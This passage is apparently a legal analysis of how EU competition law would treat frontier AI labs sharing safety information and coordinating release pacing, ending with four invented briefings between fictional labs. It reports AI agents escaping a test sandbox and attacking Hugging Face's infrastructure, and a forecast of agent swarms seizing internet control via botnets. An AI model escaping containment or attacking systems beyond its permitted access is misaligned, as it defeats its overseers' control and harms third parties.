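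EU energy labels rated washing machines from A (most efficient) to G (least efficient). The makers agreed to stop producing and importing nearly all machines in categories E to G after 1997, and most of those in category D after 1999. By the time of the decision, the parties had about 95 per cent of the market in the European Economic Area. The agreement covered 1,718 of the 2,730 models on sale in 1995, although categories D to G made up only 10 to 11 per cent of the machines sold in 1997.

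The European Commission's *Decisión de la Comisión de 24 de enero de 1999* (2000) classifies this as a restriction by object. Buyers could no longer choose a cheaper, less efficient machine. Makers that already focused on efficient models could also be certain that the other parties would not undercut them with such machines, which was valuable because sales had stopped growing.

The Commission then examined the conditions for an exemption:

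| Condition | What the Commission found |
|---|---|
| **Efficiency gains** | New machines would use at least 15 to 20 per cent less electricity. At the previous rate of progress, a 20 per cent improvement would have taken eight years instead of four |
| **Fair share for users** | Buyers would recover the higher price through lower electricity bills in 9 to 40 months |
| **Indispensability** | An industry-wide target, information campaigns and the EU ecolabel would not have worked as well |
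| **Remaining competition** | Makers could still compete on price, brand and technical features, and all of them had access to the technology for efficient machines |

The payback period made the second condition easy to meet. Washing machines lasted 12 years on average, so even a buyer who needed 40 months to recover the extra cost would save money for more than eight years afterwards.

The Commission also counted the benefits to people who did not buy a machine. CECED expected the agreement to reduce carbon dioxide emissions by 3.5 million tonnes by 2010. The Commission valued each tonne at €41 to €61, so the reduction would be worth about €144 million to €214 million. It estimated that the benefits to society would be more than seven times the increase in purchase costs, and thought they would be enough even if individual buyers saved nothing.

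Companies have reason to be careful about relying on that last point today. In its 2023 Guidelines, the European Commission accepts benefits to society only if the consumers in the affected market are part of the group that benefits, or overlap with it substantially. Cleaner air meets that test more easily than a benefit that mostly reaches people elsewhere.

The reasons for rejecting the alternatives were practical. Large retailers could have undermined an industry-wide target by ordering mainly cheap, inefficient machines. Buyers already had the energy label, but experience showed that they did not take the cost of pollution into account. The ecolabel rewarded the best machines but did nothing to remove the least efficient ones from the market.

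The makers also had to exchange information to check their progress. Each sent its annual sales in each energy category to an independent notary, who gave the others only combined figures for the previous year. The Commission found that the exchange did not restrict competition by object or by effect, so it needed no exemption. The makers needed one only for the ban on inefficient machines.

The washing machine makers had agreed on a minimum level of efficiency, which each of them was free to exceed. The car makers in the emissions case had agreed to limit how well their cars would clean emissions, so they had no environmental benefit to offer in return for the restriction.

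### What the Commission can promise in advance

CECED knew its agreement was exempt until the end of 2001 because the Commission had granted it an exemption. Companies have been unable to ask for individual exemptions since May 2004, when Regulation 1/2003 took effect. They can still rely on Article 101(3), but usually only after an authority or a competitor has accused them of an infringement.

Under Article 10 of the regulation, the Commission can still adopt a decision finding that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement or practice, either because it does not restrict competition or because it meets the conditions for an exemption. The Commission can do so only on its own initiative and only if the EU's public interest requires it. A company can suggest such a decision but has no right to one, and the Commission is not known to have adopted any.

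Informal guidance is easier to obtain. The Commission can give a company its view of a planned arrangement in a letter, often called a comfort letter. It sent none for years, and according to A&L Goodbody's *A turning point for sustainability cooperation under competition law*, the first came in 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic made cooperation between health-sector companies urgent.

In April 2020, the Commission sent a comfort letter to Medicines for Europe, an association of generic medicine makers. Hospitals were at risk of running out of drugs for intensive care patients. To prevent shortages, the manufacturers wanted to compare stocks and production capacity, estimate demand and decide together who should increase production of which drugs. In normal times, such an exchange could easily be a restriction by object, since capacity and demand forecasts are both on the Commission's list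 of information that competitors can restrict competition by exchanging.

The Commission accepted the plan on conditions. The plan had to be open to any manufacturer willing to help, and the companies had to keep records of their meetings and share them with the Commission. They could exchange confidential information only if it was indispensable for preventing shortages, could not discuss prices, and had to stop when the risk of shortages had passed.

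The Irish beef processors also faced a crisis, and official reports supported them. The crucial difference is that the processors wanted to reduce capacity to raise their profits, whereas the medicine makers wanted to produce more of the medicines hospitals lacked. The medicine makers also asked first and accepted limits on what they could tell one another.

*Comments on the revised European Commission Horizontal BERs and HGL*, a 2023 paper by the International Chamber of Commerce, argued that the Commission should make comfort letters a normal practice again. The Commission had partly done this in October 2022, when it issued a new notice allowing companies to ask for guidance on "novel or unresolved questions". But it did not want to bring back the old system, and the notice leaves companies responsible for assessing their own conduct.

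Crowell & Moring's *The European Commission issues competition guidance in the transport sector* (2025) reports that the first two letters under the notice came on 9 July 2025. One concerned a plan by the port operator APM Terminals and others to buy electric container-handling equipment together. The plan was meant to speed up the switch from diesel, according to CDE Almería's *Commission issues guidance on sustainability deal to cut CO₂ emissions*. The other letter concerned car companies that wanted to negotiate patent licences as a group.

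De Brauw (2025) noted that the Commission had taken almost three years to issue a letter under the notice. Neither letter dealt with a standalone exchange of future plans. A letter also depends on the facts the company gave the Commission, and it does not bind the courts. If Norda described its warning about batteries but left out the announcement about 1 June, a favourable letter would not cover the announcement.

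### Joint research and common standards

Companies do not need a letter if their cooperation falls under a block exemption, which exempts a whole category of agreements in advance. The research and development exemption has applied since July 2023 and runs until June 2035. It covers companies that carry out research together or pay one another to do it, and allows them to exploit the results jointly. If they compete in the products or technologies that the research could improve or replace, their combined market share must not normally exceed 25 per cent. They lose the exemption if, for example, they use the project to fix prices or limit each other's independent research in unrelated fields.

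The Commission had proposed that companies competing to develop something entirely new should qualify for the exemption only if they could show that at least three other research projects competed with theirs. The ICC and others objected that companies often keep their research secret, so nobody could count the projects reliably. The Commission dropped the condition, but it can withdraw the exemption if an agreement substantially restricts competition in innovation. The ICC knew of no case in which the Commission had started to do so.

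As with other joint projects, the exemption covers only information needed for the research. If Norda and Velin develop a fire detector together, the exemption does not protect a message about Norda's rates or about a new ship unrelated to the detector.

Companies that want to agree on an environmental standard can use what lawyers call a soft safe harbour. In the Guidelines, the European Commission considers such a standard unlikely to harm competition appreciably if it meets six conditions:

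- The procedure is transparent, and all interested competitors can take part in choosing the standard.
- Companies that do not want to take part are under no obligation to comply with it.
- Companies that do take part remain free to go beyond it.
- They exchange commercially sensitive information only if this is objectively necessary and proportionate.
- Everyone has effective and non-discriminatory access to the resulting standard.
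- The standard does not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the companies taking part have a combined market share of no more than 20 per cent.

The safe harbour is soft because it does not bind the courts, and an agreement outside it may still be lawful. The washing machine agreement might not fit within it, and would probably still have needed an exemption. Its members had far more than 20 per cent of the market, so they would have had to show that prices would not rise significantly. By their own figures, average efficiency slightly above their target would have raised prices by 1 to 2 per cent in northern Europe, but by 8 to 14 per cent in southern Europe and the United Kingdom.

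The Commission understands sustainability broadly, to include human rights and animal welfare as well as the environment, but has not created a similar safe harbour for safety in general. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, made this point when AI labs were seeking an antitrust waiver in the United States. The Guidelines' separate chapter on ordinary technical standards partly fills this gap. Such standards are also usually acceptable if the procedure is open and transparent, compliance is voluntary and everyone has fair access to the result. A safety standard could meet those conditions, unlike a private conversation between two companies about their plans.

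### The reform of Regulation 1/2003

The revision of Regulation 1/2003 gave companies a chance to ask for more certainty. The European Commission consulted the public from July to October 2025 and held a workshop in December, according to its *Revision of Regulation 1/2003*. Noerr's *Reform of Regulation 1/2003* (2026) counts 73 responses from companies, law firms, associations and others.

According to the timetable MLex reported, the member states would not agree on the new rules before 2027. Until they do, a company that wants to share its plans with a competitor for a good cause can ask the Commission for a guidance letter, but the Commission does not have to issue one.

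## Frontier AI labs: what they share and how Europe has responded

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked the US government, but not the European Commission, for legal permission for frontier labs to talk to one another about safety. Three days later OpenAI said it had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The content of those talks is not public, so a European regulator would have to start from what the labs have said about them and from the labs' earlier arrangements for sharing information.

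### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in 2023. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models, threats such as attempts to misuse them, and capabilities that could cause serious harm.

Some of the information labs share is commercially harmless. If a lab warns others that a certain sequence of instructions makes several companies' chatbots ignore their safety rules, the other labs can repair their own models while learning almost nothing about the first lab's plans. Suppose the lab instead reports that a model it is still testing can break into company networks without human help. This warning may be even more useful, because the other labs' next models might be able to do the same. But it also gives those labs an idea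 of how good the first lab's next product will be at writing software.

The announcement named the subjects that members may discuss. An outsider cannot tell from it what any of them has actually disclosed.

### Why the labs want to slow down

Amodei made his proposal on 12 September in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Constantin (2026) explains in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Amodei was calling for labs to take enough time to align their models (make them reliably do what people intend) and add safeguards, not for a halt. Outside evaluators would then confirm that the labs had done so.

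Amodei's main worry was large groups of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. A swarm of agents had already breached Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. He predicted that in six to twelve months agents would be able to seize control of the internet using a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. Others may think this forecast too gloomy.

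Amodei had also complained, in his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. In four years, he wrote, models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Anyone who agrees that institutions are too slow will be reluctant to wait for legislation before talking to competitors.

Many of the labs' employees agreed with him. In July more than a thousand people at AI labs had asked for a way to pace development. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes their argument that companies may be close to automating AI research, after which models could improve faster than anyone can learn to understand or control them. The employees added that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

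That pressure makes competition law relevant. A lab might want three more months to test a model. If it waits and its main competitor does not, it may lose customers, and the public is no safer, because a similar model is on sale anyway. If it knows that the competitor will wait too, it can run the tests with less risk of losing customers.

The Dutch mobile operators faced a similar choice in 2001, because cutting dealers' commissions would benefit an operator only if the others cut them too. In that case, each operator's uncertainty about what its competitors would do was good for customers. The labs' employees argue, in effect, that the same kind of uncertainty now pushes companies to build models they cannot control. They may be right, but a regulator would still start from the ordinary rule that each company must decide its plans independently, and would consider the danger to the public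 mainly when deciding whether an exemption applied.

### The request for a waiver

Amodei committed Anthropic to what he called embedded evaluators, outside teams with desks, badges, company laptops and almost the same access as the company's own risk staff. They may publish what they find. A lab can do this on its own, so it needs no antitrust permission.

On conversations between competitors, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, quotes Amodei as writing that the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Officials would have to allow the conversations but would not have to take part in them.

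Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, replied the same day. Constantin reports that Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and said OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access. Altman added that pacing had been a main topic inside OpenAI in recent weeks. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, posted only that Amodei was right.

These replies are easy to prove because the two men published them. As reported, however, they named no model, launch date or limit on capabilities, so a competitor would have learned little about the timing, extent and details of either company's next steps. The promise about evaluators also concerns how a lab checks its models, not how quickly it improves them.

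Altman's agreement on pacing is a little closer to the Commission's example of the chief executive who tells investors that her company would follow an industry-wide price increase. The resemblance would grow if the labs publicly announced how long each would wait for the others. The labs' show of unity led to a lawsuit elsewhere within days, as Euronews' *For once, Big Tech agreed on something* (2026) reported on 21 September.

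### Talks that had already begun

On 15 September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, told reporters in Washington that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (Claims Journal, 2026), which carries Bloomberg's account, adds that OpenAI saw no need for a waiver. Spokespeople for Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

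The talks are therefore known from one participant's statement. Lehane's remark shows that there was contact and that OpenAI says it was about safety, but not who attended, how often they met, or whether anyone mentioned an unreleased model.

It does suggest that the talks began before Amodei's essay appeared. If the three labs later delayed their models at about the same time, a regulator could seek further evidence by asking each lab for emails, notes and launch schedules from August and September, and comparing what the lab planned before the talks with what it did afterwards. But the labs might also have slowed down because they read about the same breach at Hugging Face, and companies may respond to the same public event in the same way.

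Lehane compared the talks to cooperation between airlines on safety. The comparison works for some kinds of information, since an airline that finds a crack in an engine part can warn others that use the part without revealing which routes it will fly next summer. It works less well for pacing, because a lab that explains how long it will hold back a model reveals something much closer to an airline's future route plans.

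The same distinction may explain why Amodei thought the labs needed a waiver and OpenAI did not. A legal analysis of US law on Mondaq treats exchanging threat indicators, vulnerabilities and incident reports as similar to ordinary cybersecurity cooperation, and discussing capabilities, release timing, training investment and the pace of innovation as riskier. OpenAI may have been thinking of the first kind of exchange and Amodei of the second, although neither company has said so.

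Evidence of contact between Anthropic and OpenAI is firmer for December, because on 5 December they published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. Both had told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, which in their view posed no immediate threat to the public. In the statement, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

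The joint statement is good evidence that the two labs discussed how to handle a danger and one thing their products would refuse to do, since they could hardly have published it without talking first. It is not evidence that they told each other the technical findings or what their next models could do. Customers could read about the safeguards as soon as the statement appeared, although the labs presumably knew each other's intentions somewhat earlier.

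### The objection from smaller companies

Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, saw the waiver as one of several attempts by large Silicon Valley companies to shape regulation in their favour. If AI is as consequential as they claim, he wrote, a small group of "commercially aligned companies" should not write its rules behind an antitrust waiver. According to The Indian Express, antitrust experts and some smaller competitors thought existing law already left room for cooperation against catastrophic risks.

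How far coordination would protect the largest labs depends on what they coordinate. Suppose they agree that every new model needs a safety test costing €20 million, and persuade governments or large customers to require it. The test would cost 0.1 per cent of sales for a lab with sales of €20 billion, but 20 per cent for one with sales of €100 million. Even if the test were worth the cost, the smaller lab would find it harder to compete.

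If an agreement slowed only the leading labs, a lab six months behind could use the pause to catch up. Gomez's objection is therefore less convincing against such an agreement. The leading labs' customers could still lose, because they would wait longer for better models.

Amodei may believe that his proposal would prevent a disaster, and Anthropic may also benefit from it. A regulator would not need to decide which mattered more to him, because a company's motives do not determine whether an exchange restricts competition by object.

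### Why a US waiver would not bind Europe

US antitrust officials have not been eager to grant a waiver. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any lab with a concern.

Congress could still create an exemption. According to Claims Journal, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed one for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. Release dates and the pace of development are not on that list. In September the bill was reportedly part of an annual defence bill, but Congress looked unlikely to pass any such proposal before the end of the year.

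None of this would change the position in Europe. Article 101 protects competition within the EU, and it can apply to American companies that coordinate on what they sell there. The labs also could not rely on *Ladbroke*, which concerns conduct required by law, because a waiver would allow them to talk but not require them to.

### The response in Brussels

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen made the most encouraging statement for the labs. On 16 September, she told the European Parliament that the dangers of self-improving models were becoming clearer and said she would invite leading labs to Brussels to discuss how to "support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier" (Eunews, *AI and climate*, 2026).

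Such an invitation carries political weight, particularly because von der Leyen leads the Commission, which would decide whether to fine the labs. But it does not make their talks lawful, just as official reports did not protect the Irish beef processors. National competition authorities can also apply Article 101, and customers can sue for damages in national courts.

Teresa Ribera, the commissioner responsible for competition, sounded more wary. In Madrid on 14 September she called the technology companies' warnings extremely worrying, according to laSexta's *Teresa Ribera defiende regular la inteligencia artificial en la UE*. She found it striking that two big rivals who get on very badly were both asking the authorities to regulate AI. She welcomed a discussion of safe and transparent governance, but wanted it to rest on competitive markets without concentrations of power.

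Ribera returned to the subject on 17 September at Fordham University's annual competition conference in New York. In the passage the European Commission highlighted on its news page, she said a key aim of enforcement during her term had been to stop large technology companies from using their existing dominance to gain power in AI. Such conduct falls mostly under Article 102, which covers abuse of dominance, rather than Article 101, which covers coordination between companies. Perlman (2026) reports that she also raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies. Ribera is not known to have said whether the labs' talks comply with Article 101.

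Her emphasis matches what competition authorities were doing more generally. Bologa (2026) wrote in *AI Antitrust* on 1 December that regulators in Europe and the United States were investigating the risk that companies could monopolise key parts of the AI industry.

Asked about slowing down, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier pointed to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. According to the Turkish magazine Ekonomist, he said the Commission was enforcing the Act and had sent companies its first requests for information. He also said the EU's cybersecurity agency had access to most of the most advanced models and was testing them. Companies, he said, had to comply with EU rules and prove that people could use their services safely.

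Constantin argues that much of what Amodei proposed has been binding in Europe since August 2025. Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect their models against theft and attack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. When enforcement began in the summer, Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission counts loss of control and cyberattacks among the systemic risks.

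But the Act does not do everything Amodei asked for. The competition lawyer Huijts points out in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that the Act generally does not cover internal research models or tests done before a model reaches the market. Those are the models the labs worry about most. Article 55 also requires a lab to report incidents to the AI Office, not to its competitors, so it gives the lab no legal reason to share the same information with them.

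On 4 December, Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expected to face Commission inquiries over incidents from the summer that the two labs had disclosed. There is no indication that the inquiries concern the labs' talks with one another.

According to Constantin, nobody had asked Brussels for an equivalent of the American waiver when Amodei published his essay. Regnier later said he knew of no contact from Anthropic about its proposal, though he would not comment on possible bilateral contacts. Constantin's conclusion that Europe has "nobody to ask" is true of a formal exemption, but the labs could request an informal guidance letter. To get a useful one, they would have to give the Commission a much more detailed account of what they want to discuss with one another than they have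 given the public.

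## Four private briefings between AI labs tested under Article 101

There is no known European decision on a private briefing between AI labs, so invented facts are the easiest way to see how the older cases would apply. Osmund and Tarrow are two invented frontier labs in California that sell their models throughout the EU. Two other labs have models that are about as good, and several companies give away open models that are about six months behind. One evening in November, Osmund's head of safety telephones Tarrow's and gives him one of four briefings:

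- **Briefing A:** AI agents can escape from a test environment that many labs use, and this is how to repair it.
- **Briefing B:** Osmund's unreleased model did far better than its current one in a test of breaking into company networks.
- **Briefing C:** Osmund will release the new model in March, and these are its main features.
- **Briefing D:** Osmund will not release the new model until its safeguards are ready. He replies that Tarrow will hold back its own next model in the same way.

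In the first three briefings, he listens and says nothing about Tarrow's plans. He also attends the meetings where Tarrow decides when to launch its models. The percentage for each briefing is a rough estimate of the chance that a court would find a restriction by object, since there are no similar cases to count.

### Competitors who talk outside Europe

Osmund and Tarrow are undertakings, even if a non-profit foundation controls one of them. They are competitors because customers can replace one lab's model with the other's. According to DLA Piper's *Algorithm to Advantage*, European competition authorities are already looking at such companies. For example, the Commission opened an investigation into Google in December 2025.

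Holding the call in California does not help the labs. In *Wood Pulp* (1988), the European Court of Justice held that foreign producers who sold to European buyers came under the competition rules if they implemented their cartel in Europe, wherever they had formed it. Linklaters (2017) describes a second test, which the EU courts developed in the merger case *Gencor*. Under that test, EU law applies to conduct abroad if it will foreseeably have immediate and substantial effects in the EU.

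The Court confirmed the second test in *Intel* (C-413/14 P) in 2017. Intel, an American chip maker, had made deals in China with the computer maker Lenovo for processors that it sold outside the EU. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Major victory for Intel as CJEU sends case back to General Court*, it was enough that some computers containing those processors went on sale in the EU. Intel argued that the effects in Europe were negligible. Bird & Bird's *CJEU mandates effects based assessment of loyalty rebates under Article 102 TFEU* explains that the Court rejected this because probable effects are sufficient and because it judged Intel's strategy as a whole. The case concerned abuse of dominance, but the reasoning also covers coordination between companies.

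Osmund and Tarrow would probably meet both tests, since they sell directly to European customers and a coordinated launch date would apply to those customers too. Most large models reach Europe. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that a Centre for the Governance of AI study of 375 language models found that 11 per cent came to the EU late or never. Osmund would have a better argument if the briefing concerned a model it meant to use only internally, because an authority would then have to show how that model could have an immediate effect on European customers.

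An authority must also look at the market. The think tank cep found in *Competition in GenAI* that general-purpose models had become notably more competitive than it had expected, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others competing and open models offering real alternatives. This helps the labs' case, because two of them cannot easily exploit customers who can switch to another supplier. The labs can also argue that coordination is hard because their products differ and change every few months. But cep also describes computing power as the most significant bottleneck, so a newcomer cannot quickly join the leading group.

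Rapid change makes lasting collusion harder, but it also makes advance notice of a launch more valuable. If a model leads the market for six months, a month's warning from a competitor covers a sixth of that period, compared with just over 1 per cent for a car that stays on sale for seven years.

### What a lab must disclose under the AI Act

A lab's duty to report information to a regulator does not make it safe to share that information with a competitor. Under the Portuguese banks judgment, companies can exchange what the law requires them to disclose because the exchange adds nothing to the effect of obeying the law. A confidential report to a regulator does not give competitors the information, so sharing the report with them adds a great deal to that effect.

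The AI Act's enforcement framework has been active since 2 August 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *EU AI Act provider briefing* (2026). Labs that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models prepare a Safety and Security Model Report. According to Christoph's *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (2026), the report includes how the lab evaluated the model, the conditions in which testers attacked it and how the lab assessed systemic risks.

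| What the lab discloses | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| **Model Report under the code of practice** | The AI Office |
| **Serious incidents and possible remedies** | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| **Technical documentation of the model** | The AI Office and national authorities, if they ask |
| **What the model can and cannot do** | Companies that build it into their own products |
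| **Summary of the training data** | The public |

None of these duties requires a lab to brief another company simply because it is a competitor. If a competitor is also a customer that builds the lab's model into its own products, the lab must give it the same information as other customers of that kind, but does not have to include a launch date for the next model.

A post on the European Law Blog argues that a lab's implementation strategy may show when it will release a model, how it will change the product and when outsiders will evaluate it. Model documentation may show how close a product is to completion, and safety protocols may help a competitor estimate the lab's costs. For example, if Osmund planned to give outside evaluators the final model from 11 to 29 January and to switch on its new safeguards on 22 February, Tarrow could read the plan and guess the launch date to within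 a few weeks, even if the plan never mentioned a launch.

The post is more broadly concerned with what it calls collective compliance. The EU relies on companies to help turn general duties into workable rules, partly because they know more about the technology than officials do. But companies can also learn about one another's plans at the meetings where they do this. That is a good reason to watch how labs apply the code together. It is a weaker objection to discussing how to design a reliable test, because Tarrow can learn that a test needs at least 200 attempts without learning which model Osmund will test next.

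In paragraph 372 of the Horizontal Guidelines, the European Commission says that Article 101 still applies if the law or a public authority merely encourages companies to share information, or leaves them to decide what to share. In the Commission's example, companies may share data to avoid repeating tests on animals, but not technical details that go beyond what the regulation requires or that reveal their market strategy. They can also use ranges instead of exact figures, or give the data to an independent trustee.

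Osmund can therefore report an incident in full to the AI Office and send Tarrow only the part Tarrow needs for its own safety.

### Briefing A: a way out of the test environment

Osmund's head of safety explains that agents can escape from a sandbox, which is software meant to isolate them during tests, and sends the code that prevents this. The chance that a court would treat the briefing as a restriction by object is about 5 per cent.

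Tarrow learns that its own agents may be able to escape. Every lab that uses the sandbox faces that risk, much as every Spanish lender faced the risk that a borrower would default, and Osmund did not create it by competing. Tarrow still does not know what Osmund will sell, when it will launch or how it will respond to Tarrow's moves.

The flaw is confidential because telling the public could help attackers before the labs have repaired their systems. But under the Portuguese banks judgment, information must be strategic as well as confidential for its exchange to be a by-object restriction, and a flaw in a shared tool reveals almost nothing about how Osmund intends to compete.

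An example in the Guidelines supports the same conclusion. Social media platforms tell one another who is selling counterfeit goods under a brand's name, so that the seller cannot simply move to another platform. The European Commission concludes that the exchange is not a restriction by object, given its aim, and that the information is unlikely to be commercially sensitive. It still advises the platforms to document what they exchange.

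Tarrow doesn't have to object to the call or report it, and can use the repair at once. Both labs should keep the message as evidence of how little Osmund disclosed. Osmund should also warn other users of the sandbox, including the makers of open models. If only the leading labs received such warnings, smaller competitors would have weaker security, and an authority might examine whether the exchange shut them out.

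The answer could change if Osmund added a sentence about what the lab was doing in response. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from their sandbox during a test at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's infrastructure, according to the American law firm Holland & Knight. OpenAI then paused part of its training, slowed other development and stopped work on its next model, Astra. A lab that warned a competitor about an escape like this might naturally mention such steps.

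Suppose Osmund's head of safety adds that Osmund has stopped training its next model until February. Tarrow does not need this information to repair its sandbox, and it now knows that its competitor's next model will be late. The chance of a restriction by object rises to about 70 per cent. The chance would be higher if Osmund had disclosed a planned release month, because Tarrow would not have to guess how long the remaining work will take.

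### Briefing B: a dangerous test result

In this call, Osmund's head of safety says that the unreleased model broke into 34 of 40 simulated company networks, while the current model broke into 12. She thinks Tarrow should prepare, because its next model may be able to do the same.

This briefing is the hardest of the four to judge. The result is a warning, but it also gives Tarrow an idea of how much better Osmund's next product will be at writing software. Tarrow may then hurry its own launch if it expects a large improvement, or decide it can wait if it expects a small one.

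Tarrow may also be able to infer the launch date by combining the result with what it already knows. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Lenders beware* stresses this risk in its account of the Portuguese banks judgment. For example, if Osmund's published reports show that it ran the same test about six weeks before each of its last three launches, a final result in late November suggests a launch in early January.

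Osmund can answer that a test result describes the model as it is now. Under the Portuguese banks judgment, current information is strategic only if a competitor can use it to predict conduct with sufficient precision. A single result does not reveal the price, and Osmund may block the dangerous ability before release. The Commission's list of by-object exchanges includes future product characteristics that matter to consumers, but that entry rests only on the car emissions decision, which no court reviewed.

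The chance that a court would find a restriction by object is about 55 per cent. The named model, the exact scores and the small number of leading labs all favour that result. Confidence in this estimate is low, because judges might disagree about whether the briefing was a safety warning or an early look at a competitor's product.

Tarrow's head of safety should reply at once, in writing, that he wants to hear about dangers but not about the performance of unreleased models. If Tarrow does want the performance results, it should have a clean team receive them. The head of safety cannot be on that team while he attends launch meetings.

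An exemption is more plausible here than for a release date, because early warning gives Tarrow time to test its own model and strengthen its safeguards. But Tarrow may not have needed the score. Osmund could have told it that models trained in a certain way may suddenly become much better at breaking into networks, and described a test for this.

An independent evaluator could also collect results from all four leading labs and tell them only that at least one model had exceeded an agreed danger level. If Tarrow's model had not exceeded it, Tarrow would know that at least one of the other three had, but not which. If only Tarrow and Osmund took part, Tarrow would know the model was Osmund's.

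The kind of danger tested also matters. If the test had measured how much the model could help someone make a pathogen, competitors would have learned less about the product from the result, because ordinary customers do not buy a model for that. The chance of a restriction by object might then be nearer 30 per cent. It would not be zero, because a high score could also show that the model was strong in biology, which drug companies pay for.

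### Briefing C: March, and a longer working week

Osmund's head of safety now says the new model will come out in March and will be able to work on a project for a week without supervision. She gives no price. There is about a 90 per cent chance that a court would find a restriction by object.

Tarrow learns from the call when Osmund will change its offer and what the change will be, which is close to the Court's wording in *T-Mobile*. Macfarlanes' *The 225m question* points out that information about things other than prices can be strategic. AI labs compete on how long their agents can work alone, and the Commission's list also covers commercial strategy and future product characteristics.

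Telling a competitor the month of a launch can cost customers money even if nobody mentions a price. Suppose Tarrow earns €200 million a month in the EU from its current model and expects to lose many customers when Osmund launches a better one. Tarrow does not know the launch date but thinks it could be in January, so it plans to cut its price by 20 per cent on 1 January to keep customers. If it learns that Osmund will launch in March, it can delay the cut until 1 March. If sales stay the same, its customers pay €80 million more over the two months.

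The presumption of causal connection still applies even though Tarrow said nothing and there was only one call. Tarrow's head of safety should interrupt as soon as he hears "March", refuse to discuss launches, and record that he did so. If he has already heard the date, he should tell Tarrow's lawyers and stay out of decisions about Tarrow's launch. These steps help Tarrow show that it did not use the date, but reporting the call to a competition authority would protect it better.

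Osmund might argue that Tarrow needed time to prepare its defences. That need would justify describing the danger, but not the features that will attract customers, so the exchange would almost certainly fail the condition that a restriction must be indispensable.

The answer could change if Tarrow also made a popular web browser. Osmund's model may have found security flaws in it that criminals could exploit as soon as they obtained a similar model. Tarrow's browser engineers would then need details of the flaws and a deadline for fixing them, just as they would if the warning came from a university. If Osmund sent these only to the engineers and told them not to share the deadline with Tarrow's AI developers, the chance of a restriction by object might fall to about 20 per cent. Osmund could reduce it further by giving every software company the same repair period, so that the deadline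 did not reveal the launch date.

### Briefing D: waiting for safeguards

In the last call, Osmund's head of safety says that Osmund will delay its new model until its safeguards are ready. Tarrow's head of safety gives a similar assurance, and neither names a release month. A court would probably (about 80 per cent) find a restriction by object.

Each lab no longer has to fear that its competitor will launch first while it is still testing. People who worry about unsafe AI may see this as the purpose of the call, but competition lawyers will see an understanding to hold back products, and the treaty expressly lists agreements that limit production or technical development among those it prohibits.

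Huijts distinguishes cooperation on safety from coordination that limits output or protects established companies, but one statement can do both. One way to tell them apart is to look at what ends the delay. If Osmund launches as soon as its own safeguards pass a fixed test, whatever Tarrow does, the statement is mainly about safety. If Osmund would wait another two months because Tarrow wasn't ready, the labs are limiting output. In the call, neither lab says what "ready" means, so each could stretch the word to cover a delay that suits both.

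Holland & Knight makes a similar distinction in US law between a promise to slow development collectively and a plan to invest in safety research together while each company sets its own timetable. American courts may treat the promise to slow development as automatically illegal. EU law always allows for the possibility of an exemption, but the Commission considers an exchange that amounts to a cartel very unlikely to qualify.

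Unlike the car makers, Osmund and Tarrow can point to a benefit, since they want to make their products safer. But the Irish beef processors also had a serious aim, and their agreement still counted as a by-object restriction. Even the washing machine makers needed an exemption.

The outcome would therefore depend on whether an exemption applies. Suppose a three-month delay costs European customers €300 million because they have to use a weaker model. Suppose also that the new safeguards reduce the chance of a cyberattack from 4 to 2 per cent, and that the attack would do €20 billion of damage in the EU. The expected benefit is €400 million, so the delay is worthwhile. If the safeguards reduce the chance by only one percentage point, the benefit is €200 million and the exemption fails. Labs have little evidence for estimating such small probabilities, but the Court requires gains that companies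 can quantify.

The two labs would also have to show that a private understanding was indispensable. Their best argument is that neither could wait alone without falling behind the other. An authority could reply that they might instead have written an open standard, asked the Commission for a guidance letter or let outside evaluators decide when each model was ready. The private call therefore has perhaps a 15 per cent chance of an exemption.

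An open standard would do better. According to Holland & Knight, Amodei's proposal could take the form of checkpoints, where a model that shows a certain dangerous ability must pass specified checks before its developer continues. If Osmund and Tarrow published such a standard, let any developer help write it and left each lab free to launch once its model passed, the chance of a restriction by object might fall to about 35 per cent, and they would have a reasonable prospect of an exemption if they needed one. Huijts also thinks carefully structured discussions of common safety standards are possible, provided they do not stop other companies from entering the market or expanding.

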